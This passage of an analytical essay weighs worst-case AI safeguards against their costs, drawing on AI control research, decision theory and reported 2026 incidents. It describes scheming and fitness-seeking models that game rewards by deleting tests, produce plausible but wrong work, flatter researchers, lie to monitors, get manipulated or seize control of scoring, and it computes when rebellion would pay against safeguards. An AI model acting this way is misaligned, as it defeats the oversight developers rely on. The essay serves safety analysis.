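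Shlegeris warns against confusing this situation with the search by an adversary, and he admits that he had been doing so himself until shortly before he wrote the post. Training doesn't search for a model that will harm us. There may be a few possible schemers that could get through training undetected, but what matters is how common they are. A model that training never produces can't do anything. (The behavioural selection model gives a reason to think schemers might be fairly common, but how common they are is still what matters.)

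If the company changes its training so that half as many of the models it might produce are schemers, *p* falls from 2% to 1%. With *S* at 4,500, that is worth 45 units. But closing half of the gaps that an existing schemer could use might be worth almost nothing, because the schemer can use the other half.

Another of Shlegeris's reasons concerns where effort does the most good. He suggests thinking of humanity's chance of success as a logistic function of the difference between the progress made on alignment, *a*, and the difficulty of the problem, *d*:

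Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

On a graph this is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The same small amount of progress (0.1 on the scale of *a*) therefore has very different effects:

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10.94% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 52.50% | 2.50 |
| 90% | 90.86% | 0.86 |
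| 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 |

Someone who thinks things will probably go well should therefore plan for situations worse than she expects, where the odds are closer to even, but not for the worst case imaginable, where the curve is flat again. Someone who expects disaster should instead work on situations that are better than he expects.

The company could apply this when choosing which kind of schemer to prepare for. Extra safeguards won't help against one that could defeat all of them, and they add little against one that ordinary code review would catch. They help most when the schemer and the safeguards are about evenly matched.

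This reason for worst-case thinking also has a break-even point, because the gains in the table need to be weighted by how likely each situation is. Suppose the problem is either easy, with a 99% chance of success, or hard, with a 50% chance. Effort that helps only in the hard case is worth more than effort that helps only in the easy case if the hard case is at least about 4% likely. Below that, the gain in the hard case is still larger, but it is too unlikely to outweigh the gain in the easy case.

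Shlegeris also notes that many unlikely failures can add up. If a hundred independent failures each have a 0.1% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%. He credits Ryan Greenblatt with observing that people's plans tend to be too optimistic, which is a reason to raise *p* but doesn't show by how much.

### The same choice under other decision rules

The break-even formula uses expected value, so it requires at least a rough estimate of *p*. Some people think nobody has one. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts there is a good basis for any answer. He follows the economist Frank Knight in distinguishing *risk*, where we can assign probabilities to the outcomes, from *uncertainty*, where we can list the outcomes but can't assign them probabilities.

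One old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For the agent, strategic, mild and no misalignment would each have a one-third chance. Splitting mild misalignment into overselling and cheating would lower the chance of strategic misalignment to a quarter, though we have learned nothing new about it. Sunstein calls the suggestion essentially arbitrary.

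Other decision rules do without probabilities. To compare them, suppose that running the agent is worth 300 units to the company, so that not running it costs 300 whatever the agent is like. The losses are then:

| | Strategic adversary | Mildly misaligned | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | 5,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Worst-case design | 520 | 20 | 20 |
| Don't run the agent | 300 | 300 | 300 |

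The 520 consists of the 500 units of damage that still get through and the 20 that the safeguards cost.

Under *expected value*, worst-case design is the best choice when *p* is 2% and *q* is 50%. Its average loss is 30, compared with 102 for ordinary safeguards and 300 for not running the agent. If *p* is only 0.1%, ordinary safeguards are better, with an average loss of 7 compared with about 20.5 for worst-case design.

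*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are 5,000, 520 and 300, so under maximin the company shouldn't run the agent, even if *p* were one in a billion. The rule can easily exclude every version of the agent, including one with worst-case safeguards, although people sometimes use it to defend worst-case design.

*Minimax regret* picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best available one. If the agent is a schemer, the best choice is not to run it, and the regrets are 220 for worst-case design and 4,700 for ordinary safeguards. If the agent is harmless, the best choice is ordinary safeguards, and the regrets are 20 for worst-case design and 300 for not running the agent. Under this rule, the company should choose worst-case design, because its largest regret is 220, compared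 with 300 for not running the agent and 4,700 for ordinary safeguards. Oddly, regrets depend on which options are on the list. Without the option of not running the agent, the largest regret for worst-case design would be 20.

Precautionary principles are less mechanical. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That leaves open whether the extra protection is cost-effective, which is most of the present question. Stronger versions require regulation even without proof that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these offer no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk.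 For instance, a company that refuses to run its agent may leave security flaws in its software that the agent would have found.

Sunstein later proposed a narrower principle for disasters. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. He gives three grounds: people sometimes underrate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and risk differs from uncertainty. In his 2024 essay, he argues that following maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the options offer similar gains, and choosing the safer one doesn't mean giving up a great deal.

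In the example, these conditions favour worst-case design over ordinary safeguards, because the design reduces the worst outcome from 5,000 to 520 at a cost of 20 units. They don't favour giving up the agent, which would cost another 280 units to reduce the worst outcome to 300.

The results change if a schemer could do only 50 units of damage under ordinary safeguards and 5 under worst-case design, which makes *S* 45:

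| Decision rule | Schemer could do 5,000 | Schemer could do 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with *p* at 2% | Worst-case design | Ordinary safeguards |
| Maximin | Don't run the agent | Worst-case design |
| Minimax regret | Worst-case design | Worst-case design, narrowly |
| Sunstein's principle | Worst-case design | Probably ordinary safeguards |

The rules that ignore probability favour worst-case design in the smaller case even if schemers are extremely rare, which is hard to accept when the company could use its 20 units better elsewhere. Sunstein has a similar objection to maximin. He imagines a society that faces many hazards. Some are potentially catastrophic but of unknown probability, while others are merely very bad but have up to a 90% chance of happening. A society that follows maximin might spend everything on the first catastrophic hazard and have nothing left for the highly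 likely harms.

He rejects the common complaint that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. The complaint assumes that people know the probabilities and refuse to accept even a tiny chance of the worst outcome, whereas maximin is for people who don't know the probabilities. But he also thinks total ignorance is rare, and that officials can usually put the probability within some range. That seems right for coding agents. Few people who have looked at the evidence would say that the chance of a schemer might equally well be one in a billion or 90%. Once the company has even a rough range, it has little reason to use a rule that ignores it.

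### Fat tails

The calculations so far use a single value for *S*, but the damage a schemer does could range from trivial to enormous. The average depends on how quickly the probability of damage falls as its size increases.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent does 50 units of damage, and that each tenfold increase in damage is twenty times less likely. These levels of damage add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on to the average loss, which never goes above 1. If each tenfold increase is only five times less likely, they add 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. The largest disaster counted then makes up about half of the total, so the company can get almost any total by choosing how large a disaster to include.

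A distribution has a *fat tail* if the chance of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Both of these examples have fat tails, but the average grows without limit only in the one whose tail falls more slowly. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that fat tails can come from ignorance alone. If outcomes follow a bell curve of unknown width, an analyst has to estimate the width from limited data and allow for the possibility that it is much greater than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible widths produces a curve that looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle but has far more probability at the extremes.

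In Weitzman's model, the value of a little more to live on rises exponentially with the scale of a disaster, while the probability of the disaster falls only as a power of its scale. With any finite amount of data, the exponential rise outweighs the falling probability, so the expected value of setting something aside for the worst times has no upper limit. Weitzman called this the *dismal theorem*.

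Weitzman rightly doesn't take the infinity literally. He makes the answer finite by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some minimum, but the answer then depends heavily on that minimum, which nobody knows how to set. Critics also point out that the theorem requires strong risk aversion as well as fat tails.

Navaie argues that AI safety, like climate change, involves fat-tailed risks, so average performance is a poor summary of how safe a system is. This is plausible. Developers have seen a great many mild failures and no confirmed case of a capable schemer in ordinary use, so their data are much better evidence about typical failures than about extreme ones. Still, the comparison with climate change is only an analogy, and no one has measured the tail for AI agents.

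Weitzman says the only legitimate way to avoid the problem is to have strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited. This exception may be the most useful part of his analysis for the company, which can create some of that knowledge by restricting what the agent can access. If the agent can edit only one website, the worst it can do is damage that website. If it has passwords for every server and helps to train its successor, nobody can say with much confidence how much damage it could do.

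### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

Once losses can be this large, it seems anyone could justify any safeguard by imagining a big enough disaster. Suppose somebody claims a one-in-a-billion chance that the coding agent will cause a loss of a trillion units. The expected loss is 1,000 units, fifty times the cost of worst-case design, and the company has no data to refute either the probability or the size of the loss. The same worry came up in climate policy after Weitzman's theorem. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* frames it as a question of how much to pay to guard against a tiny chance that civilisation collapses.

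The objection is a good one against that claim, but it has less force against the case for worst-case design at the numbers above. A threshold of 0.4% is one in 250, and people routinely insure their homes against events less likely than that. If someone raises *S* every time the estimate of *p* goes down, the company should reject the argument. It can guard against this by setting *S* before estimating *p*, based on damage it can describe in some detail, such as the theft of its source code or the loss of six months' research.

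It also helps to require a credible mechanism for the threat. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, would apply maximin only to threats that are in some sense realistic. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because calling a threat unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability. In practice, though, people can often tell a worked-out danger from an invented one. There is an account of how training might favour scheming, and in some experiments models have concealed what they were doing. Neither establishes a particular value of *p*, but an arbitrary story about a trillion-unit disaster has no comparable support.

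The company should also count speculative losses from both deploying the agent and delaying it. If it counts a one-in-a-billion chance that the agent causes a catastrophe, it should count a one-in-a-billion chance that delaying the agent delays a cure for a terrible disease. Sunstein warns that eliminating worst cases can also eliminate potential "miracles". These speculative losses may roughly cancel, leaving the company to decide based on the dangers and benefits it has some evidence for.

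None of this helps if the realistic range for *p* includes values above and below the threshold. Sunstein thinks no simple rule settles the hardest cases. When the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and he accepts that people may take too many precautions.

The company can often be more selective than that. Suppose it puts the chance of a schemer between 0.2% and 5%. Tighter permissions break even at 0.125%, so they are justified anywhere in that range. Round-the-clock review breaks even at 3%, so it is justified only near the top of the range. The company can therefore tighten permissions now and wait for a better estimate of *p* before deciding on the review.

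## Does a safeguard built for a strategic adversary also cover milder failures?

In the company's break-even calculation, worst-case design avoided 4,500 units of loss if the agent was a schemer, but only 4 if it was mildly misaligned. The second number may seem surprisingly low, since safeguards that can hold back a clever saboteur ought to be more than enough for an agent that skips the dull parts of its job.

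Safeguards built for a strategic adversary also prevent some of the harms from milder failures, but they do almost nothing about others. The difference depends mostly on whether the harm comes from a dangerous action or from bad work.

### Stating the claim

Suppose we listed everything the agent could do with its abilities and access while it is in use, including things no sensible agent would try. If nothing on the list would destroy the company's customer database, the agent won't destroy it, whether it chooses carefully, as a schemer would, or more or less blindly, as a careless agent would. In general, if no plan within a model's capabilities can cause a given harm, a model that isn't planning can't cause it either.

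*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out ways for developers to argue that a system is safe. In the strictest, called an *inability argument*, the developer argues that its systems are "incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting", even on a server that nobody monitors.

Most safeguards only make a harm less likely, but a weaker version of the claim still holds:

Chance of harm from any behaviour ≤ chance of harm from the most damaging behaviour

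A safeguard that works against a strategic adversary should also work against models that are less adversarial or less capable. If the most damaging plan has a 1% chance of destroying a database within a year, an agent that makes random slips has at most a 1% chance too. Buck Shlegeris relies on this reasoning in Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*. AI control is research on safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to subvert them. Shlegeris usually assumes that models consistently try to subvert safeguards, know exactly which ones they face, and can coordinate with their own copies, though he doesn't think such models account for most of the risk.

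The logic is sound, but nobody can list everything an agent might do. Testers who play the adversary find the most damaging behaviour they can think of, which may not be the most damaging one possible. For example, they might miss a forgotten clean-up script that deletes the database if it runs on 29 February, and a careless agent that runs scripts all day might trigger it. Their 1% figure would then be too low for every kind of agent.

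The claim also covers only one harm at a time. Proof that the agent can't destroy the database, for example, is not evidence that it writes good code.

### An eavesdropper who usually isn't there

Cryptographers have long reasoned this way. They assume an eavesdropper who knows how the system works, even though there usually isn't one. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Redwood Research also quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who heard from a former American official that the official's agency assumed the Kremlin would receive serial number 1 of any new device.

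The company would follow Kerckhoffs and assume that its agent knows the permission rules and what the monitoring looks for. This assumption is plausible. Shlegeris points out that a model may learn about its developer's safeguards from news reports and research papers in its training data. A developer may also teach a model about the organisation to make it more useful there.

The parallel is weaker in other ways. Shlegeris concedes that developers may control what reaches their models much better than the United States controlled what reached the Kremlin. Unlike cryptographers, developers also have some influence over whether they face an adversary at all, because they train the model themselves. *AI safety mindset*, an essay on what the field can learn from computer security, notes that "if everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary", though it calls this a large "if".

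Cryptographers also have firmer grounds for confidence. Some of their methods depend on the prime factors of very large numbers being hard to find. Nobody has proved that this is hard for ordinary computers, but there are good mathematical reasons to think so. They have also learned to distrust complexity. A wheel added to the German Enigma machine in 1926 sent each letter back through the machine a second time, which looked like extra protection but meant that the machine never encoded a letter as itself. This helped codebreakers a great deal. A company that surrounds its agent with permissions, monitors and review steps has no comparable mathematical argument that they work, and adding another layer may not help.

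The most important difference here is that a cryptographer needs nothing from the eavesdropper, and a lazy or confused eavesdropper makes the cryptographer's job easier. The company needs its agent to do good work, so a lazy or confused agent is a problem in itself. The closest counterpart in cryptography to the agent's bad work is a mistake by the sender, such as a wrong figure in a message, which even a perfect cipher won't correct.

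### Blocked actions

Suppose the company gives its agent a login that can read the customer database but can't change it. A careless agent misreads a request to remove duplicates and tries to delete every record. A fitness-seeker tries to delete the few records that make a test fail. A schemer tries to delete every record to do damage. The command fails each time, and the company doesn't need to know which kind of agent it has.

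This is a benefit because agents with modest motives can still take serious actions, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. An effective barrier would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents' goals were.

The benefit is less certain when a safeguard depends on human judgement. A reviewer looking for hidden attacks may approve code that is merely bad, and has less time to check for ordinary mistakes.

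Blocking an action can backfire. In PropensityBench, many agents under pressure turned to the harmful tool when the safe one kept failing. Similarly, if overly tight permissions keep a mildly misaligned coding agent from finishing a job the approved way, it may look for other ways, and the company then relies on having blocked those too. This is one reason *M* could be negative.

### Exploiting a gap without hostile intent

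An agent that is only trying to finish its job can therefore put pressure on a safeguard. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that this pressure doesn't require an enemy. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, he distinguishes between blocking each attack one imagines and defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Strong selection for a result can push a system into states its designers never considered, even if nobody is attacking it.

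*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* illustrates this with an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected groups of insects for having few adults. Some groups became less fertile, as one might expect. Others took longer to develop, and in others the insects ate more of one another. There are many ways to keep a population small, and selection produced several of them without any intent to thwart Wade.

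Training can lead an agent to exploit a gap in the same way. Suppose the company trains its agent on software repairs and rewards it whenever all the tests pass. In one attempt in a thousand, the agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code. Suppose this earns the reward so reliably that each round of training doubles the odds of a deletion relative to an honest repair. After ten rounds, the agent deletes the test about half the time, and after fifteen, about 97% of the time. The doubling is illustrative, but it shows how training can make a seemingly negligible fault common without anyone intending it.

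During training, the score pushes an agent towards a gap in its tests. Ordinary faults have no such pressure behind them. *AI safety mindset* gives the example of a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. NASA would fix the fault even though nothing is pushing the planets into line, because a major one-off mission has to work on the first try.

Worst-case testing can help with mild misalignment because testers looking for the easiest way past a check are likely to find some of the same gaps that a model would learn to exploit in training. The overlap is only partial, though. If reviewers miss five of a hundred ways to damage the code, a schemer can use any of the five, but a fitness-seeker will use only those that raise its score.

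A reader of *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* objected that a false assumption can be dangerous even if the system never learns that it is false. For example, a design flaw can cause a nuclear reactor to melt down even though the reactor has no understanding of the flaw. The objection is correct, so the company needs ordinary reliability engineering whatever it believes about its agent's motives.

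### Four routes from a modest motive to catastrophe

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Alex Mallen (2026) openly speculates about four ways a model whose only goal is to score well or stay in use could help bring about a catastrophe. Worst-case design affects each one differently.

*Potemkin work* is work that looks good but isn't. A fitness-seeker may produce it because it tries to do well only in ways that somebody might check. If asked to test the company's login system, it might write 400 passing tests but leave out the unusual cases where logins tend to fail. Tight permissions and audit logs won't help, because the agent did nothing forbidden.

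Mallen worries most about this in AI safety research, where good work is hard to recognise. Research on making models more capable is easier to check, since a researcher can run an experiment and see whether the scores go up. A fitness-seeking model might therefore speed up capability research much more than safety research. The direct remedy is better scoring. Mallen expects fitness-seekers to adapt quickly to a new standard, perhaps after a little training or just from a description of it, if they have learned to trust what developers tell them about scoring.

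*Instability* means that a model's motives change while it is in use. An agent may start out caring only about its current task and then adopt a larger aim. Mallen suggests that a very ambitious task could trigger this change, as could a cover-up that needs further cover-ups. An agent that wants a high score may also realise that nobody is scoring it any more and have to work out what it wants instead. The change may need to happen in only one copy of the model if that copy can pass its new aim to others through shared notes or memory files. As a milder case of a trait spreading, Mallen points to the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X.

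Worst-case design helps when an agent's motives change after launch, because it doesn't depend on the motives the agent started with. Testing the agent's propensities before launch is less useful, since the tests may measure motives it no longer has. Mallen recommends limiting how copies of the agent communicate and continuing to audit them throughout deployment.

*Manipulation* is possible because fitness-seekers may take so little to satisfy. A developer can win their cooperation with a high score, but a thief or another AI can do the same by credibly promising one. Mallen thinks it plausible, though quite uncertain, that a promise might not be necessary. If a model expects whoever ends up in power to reward the models that helped, it may start helping the side it expects to win. A manipulated fitness-seeker could behave as badly as a schemer, but safeguards that would hold against a schemer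 with the same abilities would also hold against it.

*Outcome enforcement* means taking control to secure a modest goal. Someone who only wants a quiet evening could ask the neighbours to keep the noise down or, with enough power, evict them. Likewise, a sufficiently capable agent that wants a high score might decide that controlling the scoring system is more reliable than relying on people to keep giving it one. Safeguards designed for the worst case can prevent this as long as the agent isn't capable enough to defeat them.

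According to Redwood Research, fitness-seekers pose a takeover risk mainly at capability levels where control becomes unreliable, so control doesn't fully address the danger. Mallen still expects control to help before that point, and thinks developers will probably notice fitness-seekers misbehaving before these models can take over. But if developers train against the misbehaviour they notice, they may end up with a model that misbehaves more carefully.

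So worst-case design gives real but temporary protection against changing motives, manipulation and attempts to seize control. It gives very little protection against Potemkin work, which Mallen thinks may be the main way fitness-seekers put humanity at risk.

### Bad safety research that people accept

John Wentworth had made a similar argument more forcefully in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He simplifies the future into two stages. Developers first build AI of roughly human ability that can transform research, and later build superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous unless someone first solves some hard technical problems, which developers hope to do using the earlier AI.

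In the failure that Wentworth considers typical, the developer asks the earlier AI, which isn't scheming, how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces what Wentworth calls slop, which is work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The researchers can't test it on a real superintelligence without risking their lives, so they accept it and go ahead. In one variation, the AI flatters them by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. In another, they examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but its answer is still wrong.

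Wentworth accepts 2–20% as a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but he thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere.

One reader asked whether people would notice the problem, since such an AI would also be solving long-standing puzzles in physics or biology. Wentworth replied that it could make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop about alignment. Training rewards work that evaluators like, and evaluators have predictable biases where good work is hard to verify. His answer fits Ryan Greenblatt's report that models oversold work that was hard to check, although none of that work involved aligning a superintelligence.

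Shlegeris disagreed with *The Case Against AI Control Research*, replying in its discussion that stopping early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research seems robustly good. He also counts getting useful research out of a schemer as a problem for AI control. A safeguard that guaranteed no plan could get bad safety research accepted would also keep out sloppy research, if somebody knew how to build it. But Shlegeris says his field has mostly studied how to prevent concentrated catastrophes, partly because they are simpler to study.

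Another reply is that the earlier AI may not need to solve the alignment of superintelligence at all. Developers might need only AIs that are trustworthy, wise and capable enough to take over the work of human safety researchers, and could leave the rest to those AIs. This is a smaller task, but people would still have to check whether the AIs deserve that trust, which is hard.

A third reply uses invented numbers to illustrate Wentworth's two stages. It assumes a 10% risk of disaster from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence. Spending a billion dollars on control would cut the early risk to 5%, and spending a billion on alignment would cut the later risk to 98%.

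| Spending | Survive early AI | Survive superintelligence | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Control only | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Alignment only | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |
| Both | 95% | 2% | 1.90% |

On these numbers, the commenter is right that both are worth the money. But the gain from alignment is eighteen times the gain from control, so the example also supports Wentworth's view of where the danger lies.

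Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't really debated it. Wentworth thinks scheming in early AI is either unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris doesn't. How much their dispute matters to a company depends on what its agent does. If the agent maintains a shopping website, customers will find much of the slop. If the agent does safety research, the company could have excellent protection against sabotage and still act on a wrong answer.

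### Cheap measures that a worst-case test undervalues

A company can also make the opposite mistake. Shlegeris warns that anyone who judges safeguards only against a worst-case adversary will undervalue those that work on less hostile AIs.

Some safeguards work only against mild misalignment, such as asking the agent whether it really finished the job. Suppose asking uses resources worth half a unit and prevents 4 units of loss if the agent is mildly misaligned. With a 50% chance of mild misalignment, asking prevents 2 units of loss on average, four times the value of the resources used. It would still score zero on a worst-case test, because a schemer would lie. Shlegeris suggests spending most of the effort on the pessimistic assumptions, then using judgement to give extra weight to such measures.

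Mallen also discusses deals with fitness-seekers, most notably *satiating* one by giving it most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. If the coding agent cares about its score, the company could promise it a high one at the start. The agent would then have less reason to cheat and might focus on the work. But it might also stop trying so hard, and any more ambitious motives could have more influence on its behavior. The deal wouldn't stop a schemer, which would accept the high score and keep scheming.

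Giving an AI smaller tasks may help for a similar reason. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task has little to gain from a takeover if the task is a ten-minute repair, but possibly more if the task is to run the engineering department for a year. A schemer has aims beyond the task, so dividing up the work does less to change them.

Developers can also run what Mallen calls *honest tests*, in which they openly let a model control its own reward in an isolated setting and watch what it does. If it believes the offer, a model that cares only about its current reward should accept and reveal itself, but a schemer has good reason to decline. However, a developer who withdraws every model that fails the test may end up with models that are just as misaligned but pass it.

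*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, proposes training models to be averse to risk when resources are at stake, so that they would prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The company would then pay its agents to cooperate. This could work even on some models with large ambitions.

Paying an agent that isn't risk-averse could be ruinous. If it wants as many resources as possible and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe, it will want more than half the universe to cooperate. A risk-averse agent gets less and less from each extra dollar. The paper recommends aiming for this utility function, where *w* is the agent's wealth in dollars and *α* measures its aversion to risk:

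u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

However rich the agent becomes, its utility never goes above 1. Suppose it gets nothing if its rebellion fails or if the company breaks its promise. A payment of *x* dollars then makes cooperation more attractive when

h × (1 − e^(−αx)) > r

where *h* is the chance, in the agent's view, that the company will pay, and *r* is the chance that a rebellion would succeed. With *α* at 0.01, the smallest sufficient payments in whole dollars are:

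| Chance that the company pays | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 90% | 10% | $12 |
| 90% | 95% | No payment is enough |

The first row is the paper's own example. If the agent discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. Copies of the agent may not care about payments to one another, so the paper recommends paying each one. Paying 1,000 copies would cost about $100 a day.

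Making an agent too risk-averse could prevent an unlikely rebellion but cause a lot of petty theft. An agent with *α* at 0.01 would choose a 51% chance of the $394 wage over a 99% chance of stealing $10. With *α* at 1, it would try to steal the $10, because that amount would already give it nearly all the utility it could ever have.

All this assumes that developers can train a model to have the right attitude to risk. The paper expresses cautious optimism about this, partly because a wide range of attitudes would work, and recommends that companies start by measuring how risk-averse their models already are. The idea would not improve the results of a worst-case test, which assumes an adversary that attacks whatever the company offers. But the two approaches can support each other. If tighter permissions reduce the agent's estimate of its chances of success from 50% to 10%, the payment needed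 to keep it cooperative falls from $82 to $12.

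## What does worst-case design cost, and can a developer who pays stay competitive?

The break-even calculation used an invented figure of 20 units for the company's cost of worst-case design. A real company would struggle to measure this cost, because developers have published few figures and some of the largest costs are never billed.

### Five kinds of cost

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model, including when it practises tasks during training. If the coding agent used $1 million of computing a month, monitoring at that rate would add about $200,000. Monitoring also takes staff time. When the monitors flag a likely breach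 of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

A better design can greatly reduce the computing that monitoring requires. Early in 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that its filters against misuse added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a redesign that used about a fortieth of the computing of a simpler filter tested for comparison. These filters look for dangerous requests from people. Spotting a model that hides its aims is probably harder, so the savings may not carry over.

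Safeguards also slow work down. An agent might finish a repair in ten minutes and then wait an hour for approval, although the company can hide some of the delay by running several agents at once. False alarms add more delay, especially on long jobs. A monitor that wrongly flags one action in a thousand will interrupt about 5% of jobs that take 50 actions, but more than 99% of jobs that take 5,000. OpenAI warns users of its Astra model in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the system may sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks, but does not say how often. There also seem to be no public measurements of how much human approval slows a working company's agents.

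Lost usefulness is harder to measure, because it includes work that nobody attempts. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, so other defenders had to wait for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, discusses the more drastic measure of removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. Much of that knowledge also has medical, scientific or defensive uses, and the Forum concludes that removing all of it would severely degrade a model's usefulness. Filters can have a smaller effect. The ones Anthropic tested in 2025 raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

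The fourth cost is delayed release, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence about it. The fifth is research effort, because a researcher who spends a month testing permissions against a schemer can't spend that month finding out why the agent oversells its work. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where an earlier security standard brought more staff and attention to protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but less glamorous basic security may have suffered. Nobody has measured how much effort is lost this way.

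### The price of robustness

People who plan factories, delivery routes and investments also have to decide how much bad luck to prepare for. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim studied this problem in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The "price" is how much of the best achievable result a planner gives up for protection against bad inputs.

An older method assumed that every uncertain input takes its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the planner choose a number, Γ (gamma), and find the best plan that still works when any Γ of the inputs are at their worst.

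Suppose the company has 100 hours of computing time for the weekend. Each of the agent's jobs normally takes 5 hours, but a job that goes badly takes 10. If the company promises *n* jobs and wants to survive any Γ overruns, it needs

5n + 5Γ ≤ 100

so it can promise 20 − Γ jobs. Preparing for every job to overrun means allowing 10 hours for each, which leaves room for only 10. If each job has an independent 10% chance of overrunning, the choices look like this:

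| Overruns the plan can absorb | Jobs promised | Chance of running out of time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 88% |
| Any 2 | 18 | 27% |
| Any 4 | 16 | 1.7% |
| All | 10 | 0% |

Giving up the first four jobs reduces the chance of failure from 88% to 1.7%. Giving up another six removes only the remaining 1.7%, so most planners would stop at 16 jobs.

Preparing for only four overruns makes sense if the overruns are independent. But if one model does all sixteen jobs and is trying to make the weekend fail, it can make every job overrun, and a plan that absorbs four will not help. The company can still prepare for only four, even with a hostile agent, if separate permissions limit each agent to four jobs and the agents can't coordinate. Γ is then the number of jobs an adversary can reach, rather than the number of chance overruns the company plans for.

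Image-recognition researchers have measured how much accuracy is lost by defending against worst-case inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls this loss a "robustness tax". In 2022, the best method with a mathematical guarantee against small alterations to an image labelled 84% of unaltered images correctly. Undefended systems had reached 84% four years earlier, and the best of them reached 91% by 2022. The guaranteed method was provably right on 77.8% of images when the alterations were very small, but on only 54.6% when they were three times as large, though still invisible to people.

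Losing four years of progress is a lot, but that loss comes from making the model itself robust. Much of worst-case design for a coding agent happens outside the model. An agent whose login can't delete the database can still do everything else as well as before, so a well-chosen restriction could reduce capability far less.

### What caution cost in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

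Anthropic describes its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It made some of the costliest changes months before 30 July, when it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The table lists the main interruptions in order; "RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

| When | What the developer stopped or redid | For how long | Reason |
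|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded part of an RL run | Three days of training | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments | About a month | Flawed environments and faulty training software |
| From April | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers and paused most new features | Until early summer for most teams | Its exposure was growing faster than its defences |
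| Summer | OpenAI paused RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra |
| Summer | OpenAI held its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Summer | Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | The July incidents |

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Some of its smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. If all 150 engineers on the new work at Anthropic had stayed on it for two or three months, their time alone would total 25 to 38 engineer-years. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that time would have gone to security anyway.

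These interruptions are only a rough guide to what a standing policy would cost. The summer pauses followed incidents, and stopping research to move everything to safer machines probably costs a company more than building those machines first. But a standing policy also has running costs, such as the 20% OpenAI will incur for as long as it keeps the monitors on.

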